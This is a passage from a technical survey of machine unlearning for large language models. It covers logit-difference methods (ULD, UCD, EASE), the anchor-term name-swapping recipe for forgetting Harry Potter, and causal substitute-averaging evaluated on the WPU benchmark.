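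For the main comparison, Huang and colleagues corrected a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with an offset computed from the difference between two 7-billion-parameter models. They tuned each method until its ROUGE overlap with the forgotten answers was about 39%, the same as the retrained model's. With gradient ascent, the offset version scored 75% on questions about real authors, compared with 52% after fine-tuning the large model directly. On questions about the invented authors that the model was supposed to retain, the offset version scored 41%, direct fine-tuning 51% and retraining 96%. The offset therefore protected knowledge less related to the forgotten material better than knowledge close to it.

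Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, argued that training any model to forget is the hard way around. In their method, unlearning from logit difference (ULD), they trained a small assistant to remember the forget set and subtracted its logits:

$$\ell_{\text{unlearned}} = \ell_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{assistant}}$$

The assistant also learns to give every token the same probability on retained material. Its logits are then all equal, so subtracting them doesn't change the main model's output probabilities. But on a question about a forgotten author, the assistant gives the true answer a high logit, so the subtraction makes that answer less likely. The assistant uses the first 8 of Llama 2's 32 layers, and its training adjusted fewer than 20 million added parameters.

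ULD's Forget Quality was 0.99, 0.73 and 0.48 on TOFU's 1%, 5% and 10% splits, all of which count as passes, with no loss of Model Utility. These are the best values from ten epochs, and Ji and colleagues also chose the best epoch for the competing methods. The result depended heavily on extra training data. When they trained the assistant on the original questions and answers alone, Forget Quality on the 10% split was about 10⁻⁷. Adding paraphrases raised it to 0.51. They also trained the assistant to unlearn false versions of the answers, so that it would learn the true facts rather than the general form of an answer. Without this step, ROUGE overlap on the forget set was 13%, far below the retrained model's 40%.

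The Harry Potter test of ULD was easier than Eldan and Russinovich's, because ULD only had to undo a Mistral model's fine-tuning on 400 passages from the books. BLEU, a measure of overlap with the real text, fell from 8.02 to 0.67, close to the 0.74 from before the fine-tuning. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks hardly changed. This shows that ULD can stop a model from reciting recently learned passages, but not that it can remove what Llama 2 had learned about the books from many sources.

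The subtraction also does not guarantee a plausible replacement. When Ji and colleagues applied ULD to a document about Isaac Newton, the model eventually answered a question about his birth with the claim that he was a fictional character. There is no reason to expect that answer from a model trained without that one document.

*UCD* trains one small model on the forget set and another on the retain set, then subtracts the difference between their log-probabilities from the large model's. On MUSE-News, the large model scored 20.5 for reproducing forgotten articles and 36.4 for answering questions about them, compared with 21.0 and 38.1 for the retrained model. Both scores are very close to the retrained model's, although Suriyakumar and colleagues chose the best of four values of α. However, the method needs a starting model that has never seen the forget set, and they skipped the Harry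 Potter half of the benchmark because they couldn't obtain one. *UCD* therefore can't help in the case that led Eldan and Russinovich to use a reinforced model.

According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), contrastive decoding has the advantage that developers can reverse it and the drawback that they have to keep several models in memory and run them for every answer. Anyone who obtains the original weights can also leave out the correction. Dong and colleagues add a privacy concern, since an assistant model that has memorized the forget set contains the data that the developer was supposed to remove. ULD is worse in this respect than the reinforced model, which the developer can delete once the training labels are ready.

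### Restoring what the subtraction takes by mistake

An assistant that learns about one invented author also picks up what that author has in common with others, such as the usual phrasing of an answer or the facts about a shared home city. Subtracting its logits can therefore damage retained knowledge. In November 2026, Cong and colleagues proposed a second assistant to repair the damage. Their method, EASE, aims directly at the retain-only posterior, the answer distribution of the retrained model, and calculates

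$$\ell_{\text{EASE}} = \ell_D - \beta^-\ell^- + \beta^+\ell^+$$

where $\ell_D$ are the original model's logits, $\ell^-$ those of the deletion assistant and $\ell^+$ those of the compensation assistant. Two positive weights, β⁻ and β⁺, set the strength of each correction.

Training starts by measuring how similar each retained question is to the forgotten ones. The most similar retained examples form a "near" group and the rest a "far" group. The deletion assistant learns the forget set and the near group, and learns to give a uniform distribution on the far group. The compensation assistant learns only the near group, and learns to give a uniform distribution on everything else. Suppose both weights are 1 and the deletion assistant gives a token a logit of 4, of which 3 comes from the near group. If the compensation assistant gives the same token a logit of 3, the net subtraction is 1,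 the part that comes from the forgotten author. When the model answers, EASE applies the correction only to the tokens that the original model ranks highest.

The correction doesn't have to be perfect. Cong and colleagues prove that if its error is at most ε for every answer, apart from a constant shared by all answers, then each answer's probability is within a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of the retrained model's. For example, if ε is 0.1, each probability is at most 18% too low or 22% too high. The theorem doesn't show that the two assistants achieve an error this small, so experiments have to test that.

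On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, they report the following results. The last column is Model Utility on the 10% split.

| Method | Forget Quality, 1% | Forget Quality, 5% | Forget Quality, 10% | Model Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.56 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Offset | 0.27 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.03 |
| Unilogit | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
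| ULD | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| EASE | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

EASE had the best overall score in five of six comparisons across two models, though not the best value on every measure. Offset did far worse here than in Huang and colleagues' experiments, which used a larger model and stopped training at a chosen level of forgetting. These differences in setup may explain Offset's weaker results as much as the method itself does.

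Cong and colleagues also wrote 232 questions that each ask about one forgotten author and one retained author. EASE's overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.245, which is 22% lower than ULD's 0.315. This is reduced leakage, as they say, but the retrained model's overlap was 0.282, so EASE was about as far below it as ULD was above it. Truth ratios on the 5% split are better evidence that EASE resembles retraining. Their divergence from the retrained model's distribution was 0.016 for EASE and 0.050 for ULD, although the confidence intervals overlap.

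These results depend largely on choosing the right neighbors. When Cong and colleagues picked the 40 near examples at random instead of by similarity, Model Utility on the 5% split fell from 0.63 to 0.15. Finding neighbors is easy in TOFU, where all the author profiles share one format. A developer removing a novel or a person's biography would have to find retained texts similarly close to it.

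## Swapping names: the anchor-term dictionary and the Harry Potter recipe

The contrast between two models is weakest when a prompt already names the characters. To get around this, Eldan and Russinovich replaced the names in each passage of the forget set with ordinary ones, recorded what the original Llama 2 predicted at each point, and trained the model to make the same predictions on the unaltered passage.

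### The dictionary

To find the names, they gave GPT-4 random passages and asked it to list expressions, names and entities peculiar to the books. These are the anchor terms. GPT-4 also had to suggest a counterpart for each one that would suit the text but was not unique to the books. Each call produced a small dictionary, and joining them gave about 1,500 anchor terms. Some of the entries were:

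| Anchor term | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Harry | Jon |
| Ron | Tom |
| Quidditch | Skyball |
| Hogwarts | Mystic Academy |
| Slytherin | Serpent House |
| Felix Felicis | Fortune Elixir |
| Apparition | Teleportation |

The list also included whole phrases. For example, it replaced the oath "I solemnly swear that I am up to no good" with a heartfelt promise to cause mischief.

Some counterparts are more generic than others. "Tom" could appear in any story, but "Mystic Academy" still suggests a school of magic and "Serpent House" still refers to a snake, so the translated text is still a fantasy story set in a school. This may explain some of the unlearned model's answers. It called the wizards' emergency bus the "Magic Express" instead of the Knight Bus, and the building run by goblins the "Academy of Magic" instead of Gringotts Bank.

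GPT-4 was presumably trained on the books, or at least on a lot of text about them, which made extracting the anchor terms easier. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge this and mention preliminary experiments in which extraction still worked without such knowledge. They also suggest finding unusual expressions by counting how often word sequences occur, but didn't test this.

The dictionary probably has gaps too, because sampling passages at random could easily miss minor characters. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) extracted 1,862 distinct entities from the seven novels. That count isn't directly comparable to the size of the dictionary, since the anchor terms include phrases as well as entities.

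### Why changing one embedding is not enough

A language model represents each input token as a list of numbers called an embedding. A much quicker way to swap a name would be to overwrite the embedding of "Harry" with that of "Jon", so that the model processes "Harry" as if it were "Jon".

Eldan and Russinovich rejected this because anyone can get the same effect by changing the word in the prompt and translating the reply back. It would also leave the rest of the model untouched. For instance, the model would still continue "Ron and Hermione went", which doesn't contain the word "Harry", with "to the Gryffindor common room".

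The recipe is meant to break the link between "Harry Potter" and words like "magic" or "Hogwarts". To do this, a training example has to keep the original name in the input and change only the label. For the input "Harry Potter studies", the label might be "art", because that is what the model would have predicted after an ordinary name like "Jon". If the input also used "Jon", the model would only learn something about Jon.

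For example, in one passage of their training data, Hermione clutches at Ron and tells the others to stand still while they look for a cup. The label is "her" where the book has "Ron", and "Jack" where it has "Harry". The first token of "Ravenclaw" gets the label "the", and when the characters direct their wands somewhere, "wands" gets the label "gaze". The model still reads the original text up to each of these points, including the names "Hermione" and "Ron", so it learns to give an ordinary continuation in the kind of context that used to prompt one from the books.

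### "Hi, my name is Jon"

Name swapping creates a problem of its own. Suppose that the book contains this sentence:

> Harry went up to him and said, "Hi, my name is Harry".

In the translated version, Jon goes up to him and says "Hi, my name is", and the model predicts "Jon". But that prediction becomes the label for the original sentence, so the model learns that a boy called Harry introduces himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich found that training on such labels led to inconsistent completions. Uncorrected name swapping therefore damages what the model knows about the words "my name is", which was also their criticism of the reversed loss.

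They made two corrections. After an anchor term's first appearance in a block of text, later ones don't count toward the loss, so the second "Harry" in the example has no effect on training. They also lowered the logits of counterparts whose anchor terms had already appeared.

The second correction covers cases that the first one misses. Suppose the book continues with "Then he", but the model, given the translated text, assigns "Jon" a higher probability than "he". Since "he" is not an anchor term, this position still counts toward the loss, and the label would be "Jon". The correction lowers the logit of "Jon" so that "he" becomes the label instead.

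With the first correction, the model gets no training at the places where the story repeats a name. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, kept those places in the training. They located every mention of the person to be forgotten with a coreference tool, which finds all the expressions that refer to the same person. At those positions they moved the probability of the replacement name back to the original one. Where the story repeats Harry's name after "my name is", the model then learns to say "Harry", which is the right answer even for a model with no knowledge of the books.

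### Lining up the two texts

Each prediction on the translated text has to be matched to the right place in the original, but the two texts usually differ in length. Suppose that the tokenizer splits "Hogwarts" into two tokens and "Mystic Academy" into three:

| Original text so far | Tokens | Translated text so far | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry | 1 | Jon | 1 |
| Harry saw | 2 | Jon saw | 2 |
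| Harry saw Hogwarts | 4 | Jon saw Mystic Academy | 5 |
| Harry saw Hogwarts and | 5 | Jon saw Mystic Academy and | 6 |

The label for the token after "Harry saw Hogwarts and" has to come from the sixth position of the translated text. The fifth position gives a prediction for the word after "Mystic Academy", which might well be "and". Using that prediction would put the labels one token out of step, and every later anchor term could make the mismatch worse. Searching for the terms is also slightly awkward because Llama 2 tokenizes "Harry" differently depending on whether a space comes before it.

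Eldan and Russinovich set out the whole procedure as Algorithm 1. For each block of the forget set, a program does the following:

1. It goes through the block token by token. If the next tokens form an anchor term, it adds the counterpart to the translated block and skips to the end of the term. Otherwise it copies the token. Each time, it records the position it has reached in the translated block.
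2. It runs the original model on the translated block and uses the recorded positions to pick out the predictions that correspond to the original text.
3. It runs the reinforced model, the copy trained further on the books, on the original block.
4. It combines the two sets of logits and stores the result as the target for the original block. The token with the highest logit becomes the label.

The printed version omits the corrections for repeated names. It also records only one position for an entire anchor term, so a working program needs an extra rule for the tokens inside a name such as "Ravenclaw", which is four tokens long. Eldan and Russinovich leave details like these to their published code.

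### Combining the swap with the contrast

Step 4 uses the contrast formula with one change. The baseline is now the original model's logits on the translated text:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}})$$

The change makes the most difference where the contrast alone was weakest. Take the prompt "Harry Potter's two best friends are", with α = 5 and these made-up logits:

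| Token | Original model, original text | Reinforced model, original text | Original model, translated text | Score from contrast alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 14 | 14.1 | 5 | 13.5 | −40.5 |
| Hermione | 13.5 | 13.6 | 4 | 13 | −44 |
| a | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Further training on the books raised the logit for "Ron" by only 0.1, so the contrast alone leaves "Ron" as the top token. But the logit is 9.1 higher than it was on the translated text, and subtracting five times that difference moves "Ron" out of first place, so the label becomes "a". Given this prompt, Eldan and Russinovich's unlearned model generated "a talking cat and a dragon" as the two friends.

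The combination also helps when further training only changes the order of "Ron" and "Hermione". Both names are much less likely in the translated text, so the formula penalizes both.

However, it also penalizes names that belong in the sentence. After "Hi, my name is", the reinforced model predicts "Harry", while the original model, given the translation, predicts "Jon". The formula then pushes "Harry" even further down, so the corrections for repeated names become even more necessary.

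### Training

The forget set, including the synthetic articles and discussions, contained about 3.1 million tokens, which Eldan and Russinovich divided into blocks of 512. They trained the reinforced model with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, then trained the original model on the new labels for two passes with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Both runs used 128 blocks per weight update.

"Who's Harry Potter?" states that roughly 150 updates are enough, but its results stop at 120, and two passes over 3.1 million tokens would take only about 95. The benchmark scores it presents first are identical to those after 80 updates, so its main example probably comes from that point.

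They also tried the recipe on Phi-1.5, a smaller Microsoft model trained on synthetic text, after adding the forget set to its training data. They report very similar results but give no figures.

### How they measured familiarity

Eldan and Russinovich used two familiarity scores, one based on what the model writes and the other on the probabilities it gives to the next token.

For the completion score, GPT-4 wrote 300 prompts, each based on a 300-word excerpt chosen at random from the books. Some named main characters, while others gave only a hint, such as a three-headed dog. GPT-4 then looked for anything in the model's completion that showed knowledge of the books and wasn't already in the prompt. A name or detail found only in the books counted five times as much as a typical theme, such as wizardry, that the prompt had not suggested. Apparent lucky guesses scored zero. GPT-4 was an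 inaccurate judge, so the researchers also checked the final model's completions by hand.

For the probability score, they chose 30 of these prompts and adapted them so that the next token would show whether the model knew the books. They sorted the likely tokens by hand into generic ones and ones specific to the books. The score is the total probability of the book-specific tokens, averaged over the prompts.

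Both scores fell quickly:

| Updates | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion score | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Probability score | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The completion score is hard to interpret because Eldan and Russinovich don't explain how they scaled it. If it is the average number of points per prompt, the original model's 0.290 means 87 points in total, so at most 17 of its 300 completions could have revealed a name or detail unique to the books. That would make the test rather undemanding. If they instead divided the total by the maximum of 1,500 points, the limit is 87 completions. Either way, the final score of 0.007 is at most about 11 points, too few to show whether the model continued to forget after 80 updates.

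### What happened to individual predictions

The prompt "Harry Potter studies" shows the change in more detail. These are the probabilities of some possible next tokens:

| Next token | Original model | 40 updates | 80 updates | 120 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 0.224 | 0.183 | 0.076 | 0.000 |
| at | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.211 | 0.094 |
| the | 0.086 | 0.200 | 0.275 | 0.574 |
| law | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.034 | 0.027 |

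The probability of "magic" fell slowly. After 60 updates it was still 0.178, about four-fifths of its original value, although the average probability score had already fallen by 95%. By the end, "the" had more than half of the total probability. Training on a single label per position encourages this kind of concentration. The zeros must come from rounding or from leaving out unlikely tokens, since a softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability.

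In another prompt, Harry climbs the headmaster's tower to tell "Professor" something. The original model gave "D", the start of "Dumbledore", a probability of 0.72 and "McG", the start of "McGonagall", 0.28. After 20 updates, these had dropped to 0.13 and 0.19, but "S" had risen from zero to 0.25, and "Qu" and "Min" to about 0.04 each. These could be the beginnings of Snape, Quirrell and Minerva, which are also teachers' names in the books. If so, probability initially shifted to the next most likely names, much as it does under the reversed loss. But "Qu" and "Min" were gone by 40 updates and "S" by 100, presumably because the new labels discouraged these names too.

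The link between Harry's scar and his forehead was more persistent. In one prompt, Harry feels his scar during a Defense Against the Dark Arts class, and the text stops at "on his". The original model was practically certain that the next token was "fore", for "forehead". After 120 updates, "hand" was the most likely token at 0.62, but "fore" still had 0.19. People do get scars on their foreheads, so a model unfamiliar with the books might sometimes guess this too. Still, an average can hide a weak spot like this, because a probability of 0.19 on one of 30 prompts adds only 0.006 to the average, which equals the entire final score.

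Most of the completions that Eldan and Russinovich published are fluent but wrong. Harry's best friends at school become Sarah and Emily, and Ron and Hermione go to the park to play basketball. In their shorter account for Microsoft Research, Eldan and Russinovich attribute the made-up answers to Llama 2's tendency to invent something when asked about an unfamiliar name. That explanation is reasonable, but the recipe also reinforces the tendency, because its labels come from the same model and rarely, if ever, train it to answer "I don't know." The researchers also found a few leaks, and they released the model so that other people could look for more.

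### What anchor terms achieve alone

Eldan and Russinovich also tried the name swap without the contrast, by setting α to zero. This worked much better than the contrast without the name swap. They searched for settings that would match the familiarity score of the full recipe while preserving as much general ability as possible, and they succeeded in matching it. The resulting model did worse on almost every benchmark, though:

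| Benchmark | Original model | Full recipe, 80 updates | Anchor terms alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.440 | 0.416 | 0.40 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.744 | 0.728 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.798 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.560 | 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.334 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.762 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.665 | 0.61 |

The full recipe lowered average accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and anchor terms alone lowered it by about 3. The largest part of the extra loss, more than a third, came from the 5.5-point gap on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Inconsistent names could plausibly damage that skill in particular, although Eldan and Russinovich don't discuss this.

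The evidence for combining the two parts is fairly weak. It comes from one comparison on one model, without error bars, and the two versions compared had to match on a familiarity score that was close to its minimum. Liu and colleagues interpreted the ablation as showing that name swapping accounts for most of the method's effect. They left out the reinforced model when they reimplemented the method for their own experiments, so their version is closer to the last column of the table than to the full recipe.

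### Keeping the substitutions consistent

Joining dictionaries from many separate calls can create contradictions, since one call might turn Harry into Jon and another into Jack. Even with a consistent dictionary, Harry's friends can have different names in different blocks, because the labels are predicted one block at a time.

*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such contradictions knowledge conflict and cites the Harry Potter recipe as an example. Some conflicts are explicit, such as when one training passage gives Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another gives it as Tokyo. Others are implicit, such as when separate changes to his father and grandfather produce an impossible family tree.

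To measure the effect, they calculated the gradient each passage would produce in a Llama 3 model and compared the gradients in pairs. Fewer than 10% of pairs pulled the weights in opposing directions when the passages were true and about one person, compared with nearly half when the passages were invented independently of one another. They argue that such conflicts disturb the weights more and damage unrelated knowledge, and report that a conflict-free set of passages reduced the damage but took more computation to prepare. The figure of nearly half comes from invented biographies, so it may not apply to Harry Potter labels, many of which are ordinary words such as "the" or "her".

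Other researchers have worked out rules for consistent substitution, mostly for purposes other than unlearning. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, needed Harry Potter questions without the names to measure what a model knows. Their table has 83 rules, and the program applies the longest names first because it could otherwise replace "Hermione" and leave "Granger" behind. For one experiment, they gave every character and place five counterparts and never mixed the sets, so each of the five versions describes a consistent fictional world. The table changed nothing in 11 of their 96 question-and-answer pairs, which contained none of the listed names.

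Two privacy projects automate more of the work. In *Privacy-Preserving RAG by Concealing Sensitive Information from External LLMs* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-V3 writes a replacement table for each document. Its instructions require consistent replacements across forms of a name, such as "John", "John Jordan" and "John's", and across related places, such as Saudi Arabia and Riyadh. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) stores each substitute and reuses it throughout a collection of documents, so "John Smith" always gets the same new name. A shared store like this would have prevented contradictory entries in the Harry Potter dictionary.

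Pronouns and shortened names remain difficult. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset made by swapping entities automatically, lists both among its limitations because its software doesn't update them. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) used more thorough checks when renaming characters in a benchmark about mock politeness. Software confirmed that every replacement was reversible, and two language models checked the results for consistency. The researchers still had to drop 17 of 525 questions because they had unresolved problems or depended on a name. With the new names, four of the five models lost between 3.5 and 9.7 percentage points of accuracy on average, although the plot and dialogue were unchanged. Models evidently rely heavily on names to interpret a story, which helps explain why swapping them is so effective.

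There is also some evidence that models can learn a consistent set of substitutions about as readily as the truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), small models trained on Wikipedia text with one fixed mapping of entities preferred the true paragraph to the altered one in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. The largest had 86 million parameters, and unlike Llama 2 before unlearning, none had already learned the true version.

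Even when names are replaced consistently, someone has to decide how generic each counterpart should be. *Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find the sensitive part of an answer and replace only that part with something vaguer of the same type. The father of the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa changes from a civil engineer to someone who "works in a technical field". This avoids inventing a new career for him but still reveals something about the old one. For her full name, the method produces the sentence "The author's full name is a private individual", which reveals nothing about the name but makes little sense.

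*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses no dictionary. Its method, PERMU, adds random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the subject of a question, which makes it hard for the model to recall facts about that subject. The most likely next tokens then tend to come from grammar and context. PERMU subtracts the original predictions from the noised predictions and trains the model toward the result, much as Algorithm 1 compares predictions on translated text with those of a model that knows the books. The noise is temporary and used only to build training targets, unlike the embedding swap that Eldan and Russinovich rejected. However, the method needs a name to disrupt, and a page from a novel can depend on the plot without naming anyone.

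## Averaging over many substitutes: a causal account of name swapping

Eldan and Russinovich swapped about 1,500 expressions because they wanted the model to forget a whole fictional world. A request to forget one person requires a narrower change. Liu and colleagues, who had reimplemented the name swap without the reinforced model, noticed that it can be selective, because swapping a single name leaves the other names in the text unchanged. They tried to explain why the swap works, which led them to average over many substitute names.

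### Forgetting the historian but not the village

They call the task targeted unlearning. The developer names a target, usually a person, and supplies documents about the target, such as a Wikipedia page. The model should forget what those documents say about the target and keep everything else, including other facts on the same page. Their running example is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in 1819 in Rantzau, a village in Holstein. After unlearning, the model shouldn't know where Wattenbach was born but should still know that Rantzau is in Holstein.

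Targeted unlearning therefore defines what to forget by subject instead of by document. Its goal differs from that of retraining without the page, which might also remove the fact about Rantzau.

### Knowledge as a confounder

The explanation comes from causal inference. Suppose coffee drinkers get lung cancer more often than other people, but only because more of them smoke. Smoking is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither affects the other. To estimate the effect of coffee itself, a researcher can compare coffee drinkers with non-drinkers separately among smokers and non-smokers, then average the two results, weighting each by that group's share of the population.

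In the language-model version, *X* is the text so far, *Y* is the next token and *E* is the set of facts about the target. Take the text "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of". The year in the text and the name of the town that follows both come from the facts of his life, so *E* influences both *X* and *Y*. Liu and colleagues imagine parallel universes in which those facts differ. In one of them, for instance, he was born in New York in 1923. They want the prediction that depends on the text alone, with his actual life taken out of it:

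$$p(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e)$$

The *do* means that somebody sets the text to *x*, so the text no longer carries information about which life is the real one. The right-hand side is the average of the predictions for each possible life *e*, weighted by how common that life is. It has the same form as the average over smokers and non-smokers.

An ordinary prediction by someone who had never heard of Wattenbach would use different weights:

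$$p(Y \mid X=x) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e \mid X=x)$$

Here the text counts as evidence. The year 1819 rules out most lives, and the name "Wilhelm" makes a German one more likely. A retrained model would use such clues, so even a perfect estimate of the *do* formula would not generally match the retrained model.

### Three steps and an average

The developer has only one model, and it learned the facts of this universe. To find out what it would predict if Wattenbach had lived another life, Liu and colleagues borrow the life of somebody else:

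1. They change the target's name in the text to a substitute, such as Paul Marston.
2. They run the original model on the changed text, after an instruction to complete a passage about Paul Marston. The instruction helps when the text contradicts what the model knows about the substitute. If the substitute were Alan Turing, for example, the text would put his birth in 1819.
3. They change the name back. Wherever the original passage mentions Wattenbach, they move the probability of "Paul Marston" to "Wilhelm Wattenbach", so the passage stays about the same man.

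They repeat this with 20 substitutes and take the plain average of the 20 distributions as the teacher distribution.

The effect is easiest to see with three substitutes and the question of where Wattenbach was born. The names below are from their list, but the probabilities are made up, and each answer counts as a single token:

| Answer | Paul Marston | Giovanni Carbone | Elsa Nordström | Average |
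|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Naples | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Uppsala | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| I don't know | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A model trained toward the first column alone would learn that Wattenbach came from Leeds and give that answer 70% of the time. Training toward the average prevents it from favoring any one town.

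Averaging can also make "I don't know" the most likely single answer. Each town's probability shrinks as the number of substitutes grows, because the town is likely under only one of them, while "I don't know" stays at 0.10 because it has that probability under every substitute. With 20 substitutes from different towns, each town would have a probability of only 0.035. This is probably how a model trained on an average of confident guesses can learn to say it doesn't know, even though no training example contains a refusal.

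The choice of names matters more than you would expect from the formula, in which the substitutes represent everyone in the real world. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names because lesser-known ones worked better, so most of the "lives" are the model's guesses about people it has no information about. Six of the 20 names sound German, including Siegfried Drescher and Heinrich Pfeiffer. If the question were about Wattenbach's country of birth instead of his town, the answers for those six could easily agree, and "Germany" might remain the top answer. That wouldn't necessarily be leakage, since anyone could guess the country from his name.

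### Training toward the average

The training itself is a fine-tuning run on the target's Wikipedia page. At every position in the page, the new model (the student) learns to match the teacher distribution by minimizing

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p_{\theta'}) = \sum_y \hat p(y)\log\frac{\hat p(y)}{p_{\theta'}(y)}$$

where $\hat p$ is the averaged teacher distribution and $p_{\theta'}$ is the student's. *RKLD* used this divergence the other way round. In this direction, the loss is large when the student gives too little probability to something the teacher finds likely, so the student can't settle on Leeds and ignore Naples and Uppsala.

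The direction of the divergence also affects how fast the student unlearns an answer it gives confidently. Suppose the student gives "Rantzau" a probability of 0.99, the teacher gives it 0.001, and all other tokens are treated as one. The gradient on the logit for "Rantzau" is then 0.989 with this loss but only about 0.11 with the reversed one, and the gap widens as the student's confidence approaches 1. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. Its teacher is a frozen copy of the model that isn't shown the question. Putting the teacher first in the divergence worked better for confidently memorized answers. The trained model often responded to forgotten questions with an empty answer.

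### Two assumptions

The causal argument assumes that the preceding text influences the next token, and not the reverse. Liu and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, "Germany is the birth country of" followed by "Wattenbach". The writer presumably chose "Germany" because the sentence was going to be about Wattenbach, so the later word determined the earlier one.

The three steps could backfire on this sentence. The text before the blank contains no name to change. The instruction asks for a passage about Paul Marston, so the model would probably continue with his name. The third step would then move that probability to "Wilhelm Wattenbach", and the student would learn the true completion. Some of this would be harmless copying, since the student's own instruction names Wattenbach, but the procedure would not weaken the link between this text and his name.

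Liu and colleagues reply that Wikipedia sentences mostly begin with the person's name. For other documents, they suggest first rewriting the text in Wikipedia style, though the facts in the rewrite need not be true. They found that training on fictitious biographies written by GPT-4 worked nearly as well as training on the real pages, but they report no test on reversed sentences. Their benchmark couldn't reveal the problem either, because GPT-4 had to put the target's full name in every question about the target, which excludes questions like "Which historian was born in Rantzau?"

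The other assumption is that knowledge about everything else stays fixed while the target's life varies. This is harder to defend when other facts depend on that life. If an article on Rantzau lists Wattenbach among the people born there, moving his birth to Leeds also changes the village's history. An appendix restates the formula to condition explicitly on the rest of the world, but then assumes that every life remains equally likely given that world, so the problem remains.

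The assumption is more reasonable for obscure people, whom few other texts mention. In *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) point out that for somebody as famous as Taylor Swift, it is hard even to separate the material to forget from the material to keep, because so many training texts mix the two.

### What changed from the 2023 recipe

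In this account, the Harry Potter recipe is the special case with one substitute per name. Liu and colleagues list three improvements: averaging over several substitutes, changing the name back, and instructing the model to use the substitute's knowledge.

They tested each one by removing it. Without the instruction, the model made up more answers and was easier to attack. Without the change back, it answered about the wrong person. In that test they used celebrities as substitutes, and Donald Trump stood in for the actress Dany Robin. When they asked for Robin's birth name, the model replied that Donald Trump's birth name was Donald John Trump.

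Another difference, which they don't list, is that Eldan and Russinovich kept only the most likely token as a label, whereas the student here learns the whole distribution. Single labels would discard the spread that averaging creates. In the example with three substitutes, the label would be Leeds, Naples or Uppsala, and the model would learn to give that one wrong town confidently.

### The WPU benchmark

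In TOFU, a model learns about invented authors through a short round of fine-tuning, and the benchmark's scores do not separate facts to forget from facts to keep within one document. Liu and colleagues built Wikipedia Person Unlearning (WPU) to test targeted unlearning on knowledge from pretraining. It covers 100 real people whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 2,000 views a month. GPT-4 wrote up to 20 questions from each page, and the researchers kept only those that Llama 2 could answer without the page. They dropped anyone with fewer than four such questions.

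The result was 476 questions about the targets. Another 1,826 "hard-retain" questions cover things linked from their pages, such as Rantzau, and 493 cover unrelated celebrities. The researchers had models forget 2, 20 or 100 people at once and judged them on five criteria:

| Criterion | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Unlearning efficacy | Give no correct information about the target |
| Model utility | Answer other questions correctly, including those about things on the target's page |
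| Response quality | Answer sensibly when asked about the target |
| Hallucination avoidance | Admit that it has no information, without inventing any |
| Adversarial robustness | Keep the information hidden under two kinds of attack |

The fourth criterion departs from the retraining standard, which allows invented answers. It is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because GPT-4 counted an answer as admitting ignorance if it said that the person didn't exist or was a fictional character. A model can therefore get full marks for calling a real historian fictional, even though that claim is itself invented.

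Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, consider WPU a realistic test because people who ask for deletion usually have a modest online presence. They also found that it checks what a model still knows about places and organizations connected with the target, but not about people of the same profession. If the target is a German historian, damage to what the model knows about other German historians could go unnoticed. They added 1,144 questions about people of the same profession for the 20-person version.

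### Results on WPU

With 20 substitutes, Llama-2-7B did well on all five criteria, while every competing method was weak on at least one. It needed no retain set, and training took less than ten minutes on two graphics cards. Liu and colleagues scored these GPT-4 ratings from 0 to 1:

| Method | Hides the facts | Answer quality | Admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
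| NPO | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Instruction to act ignorant, no training | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Name swap, 2023 style | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
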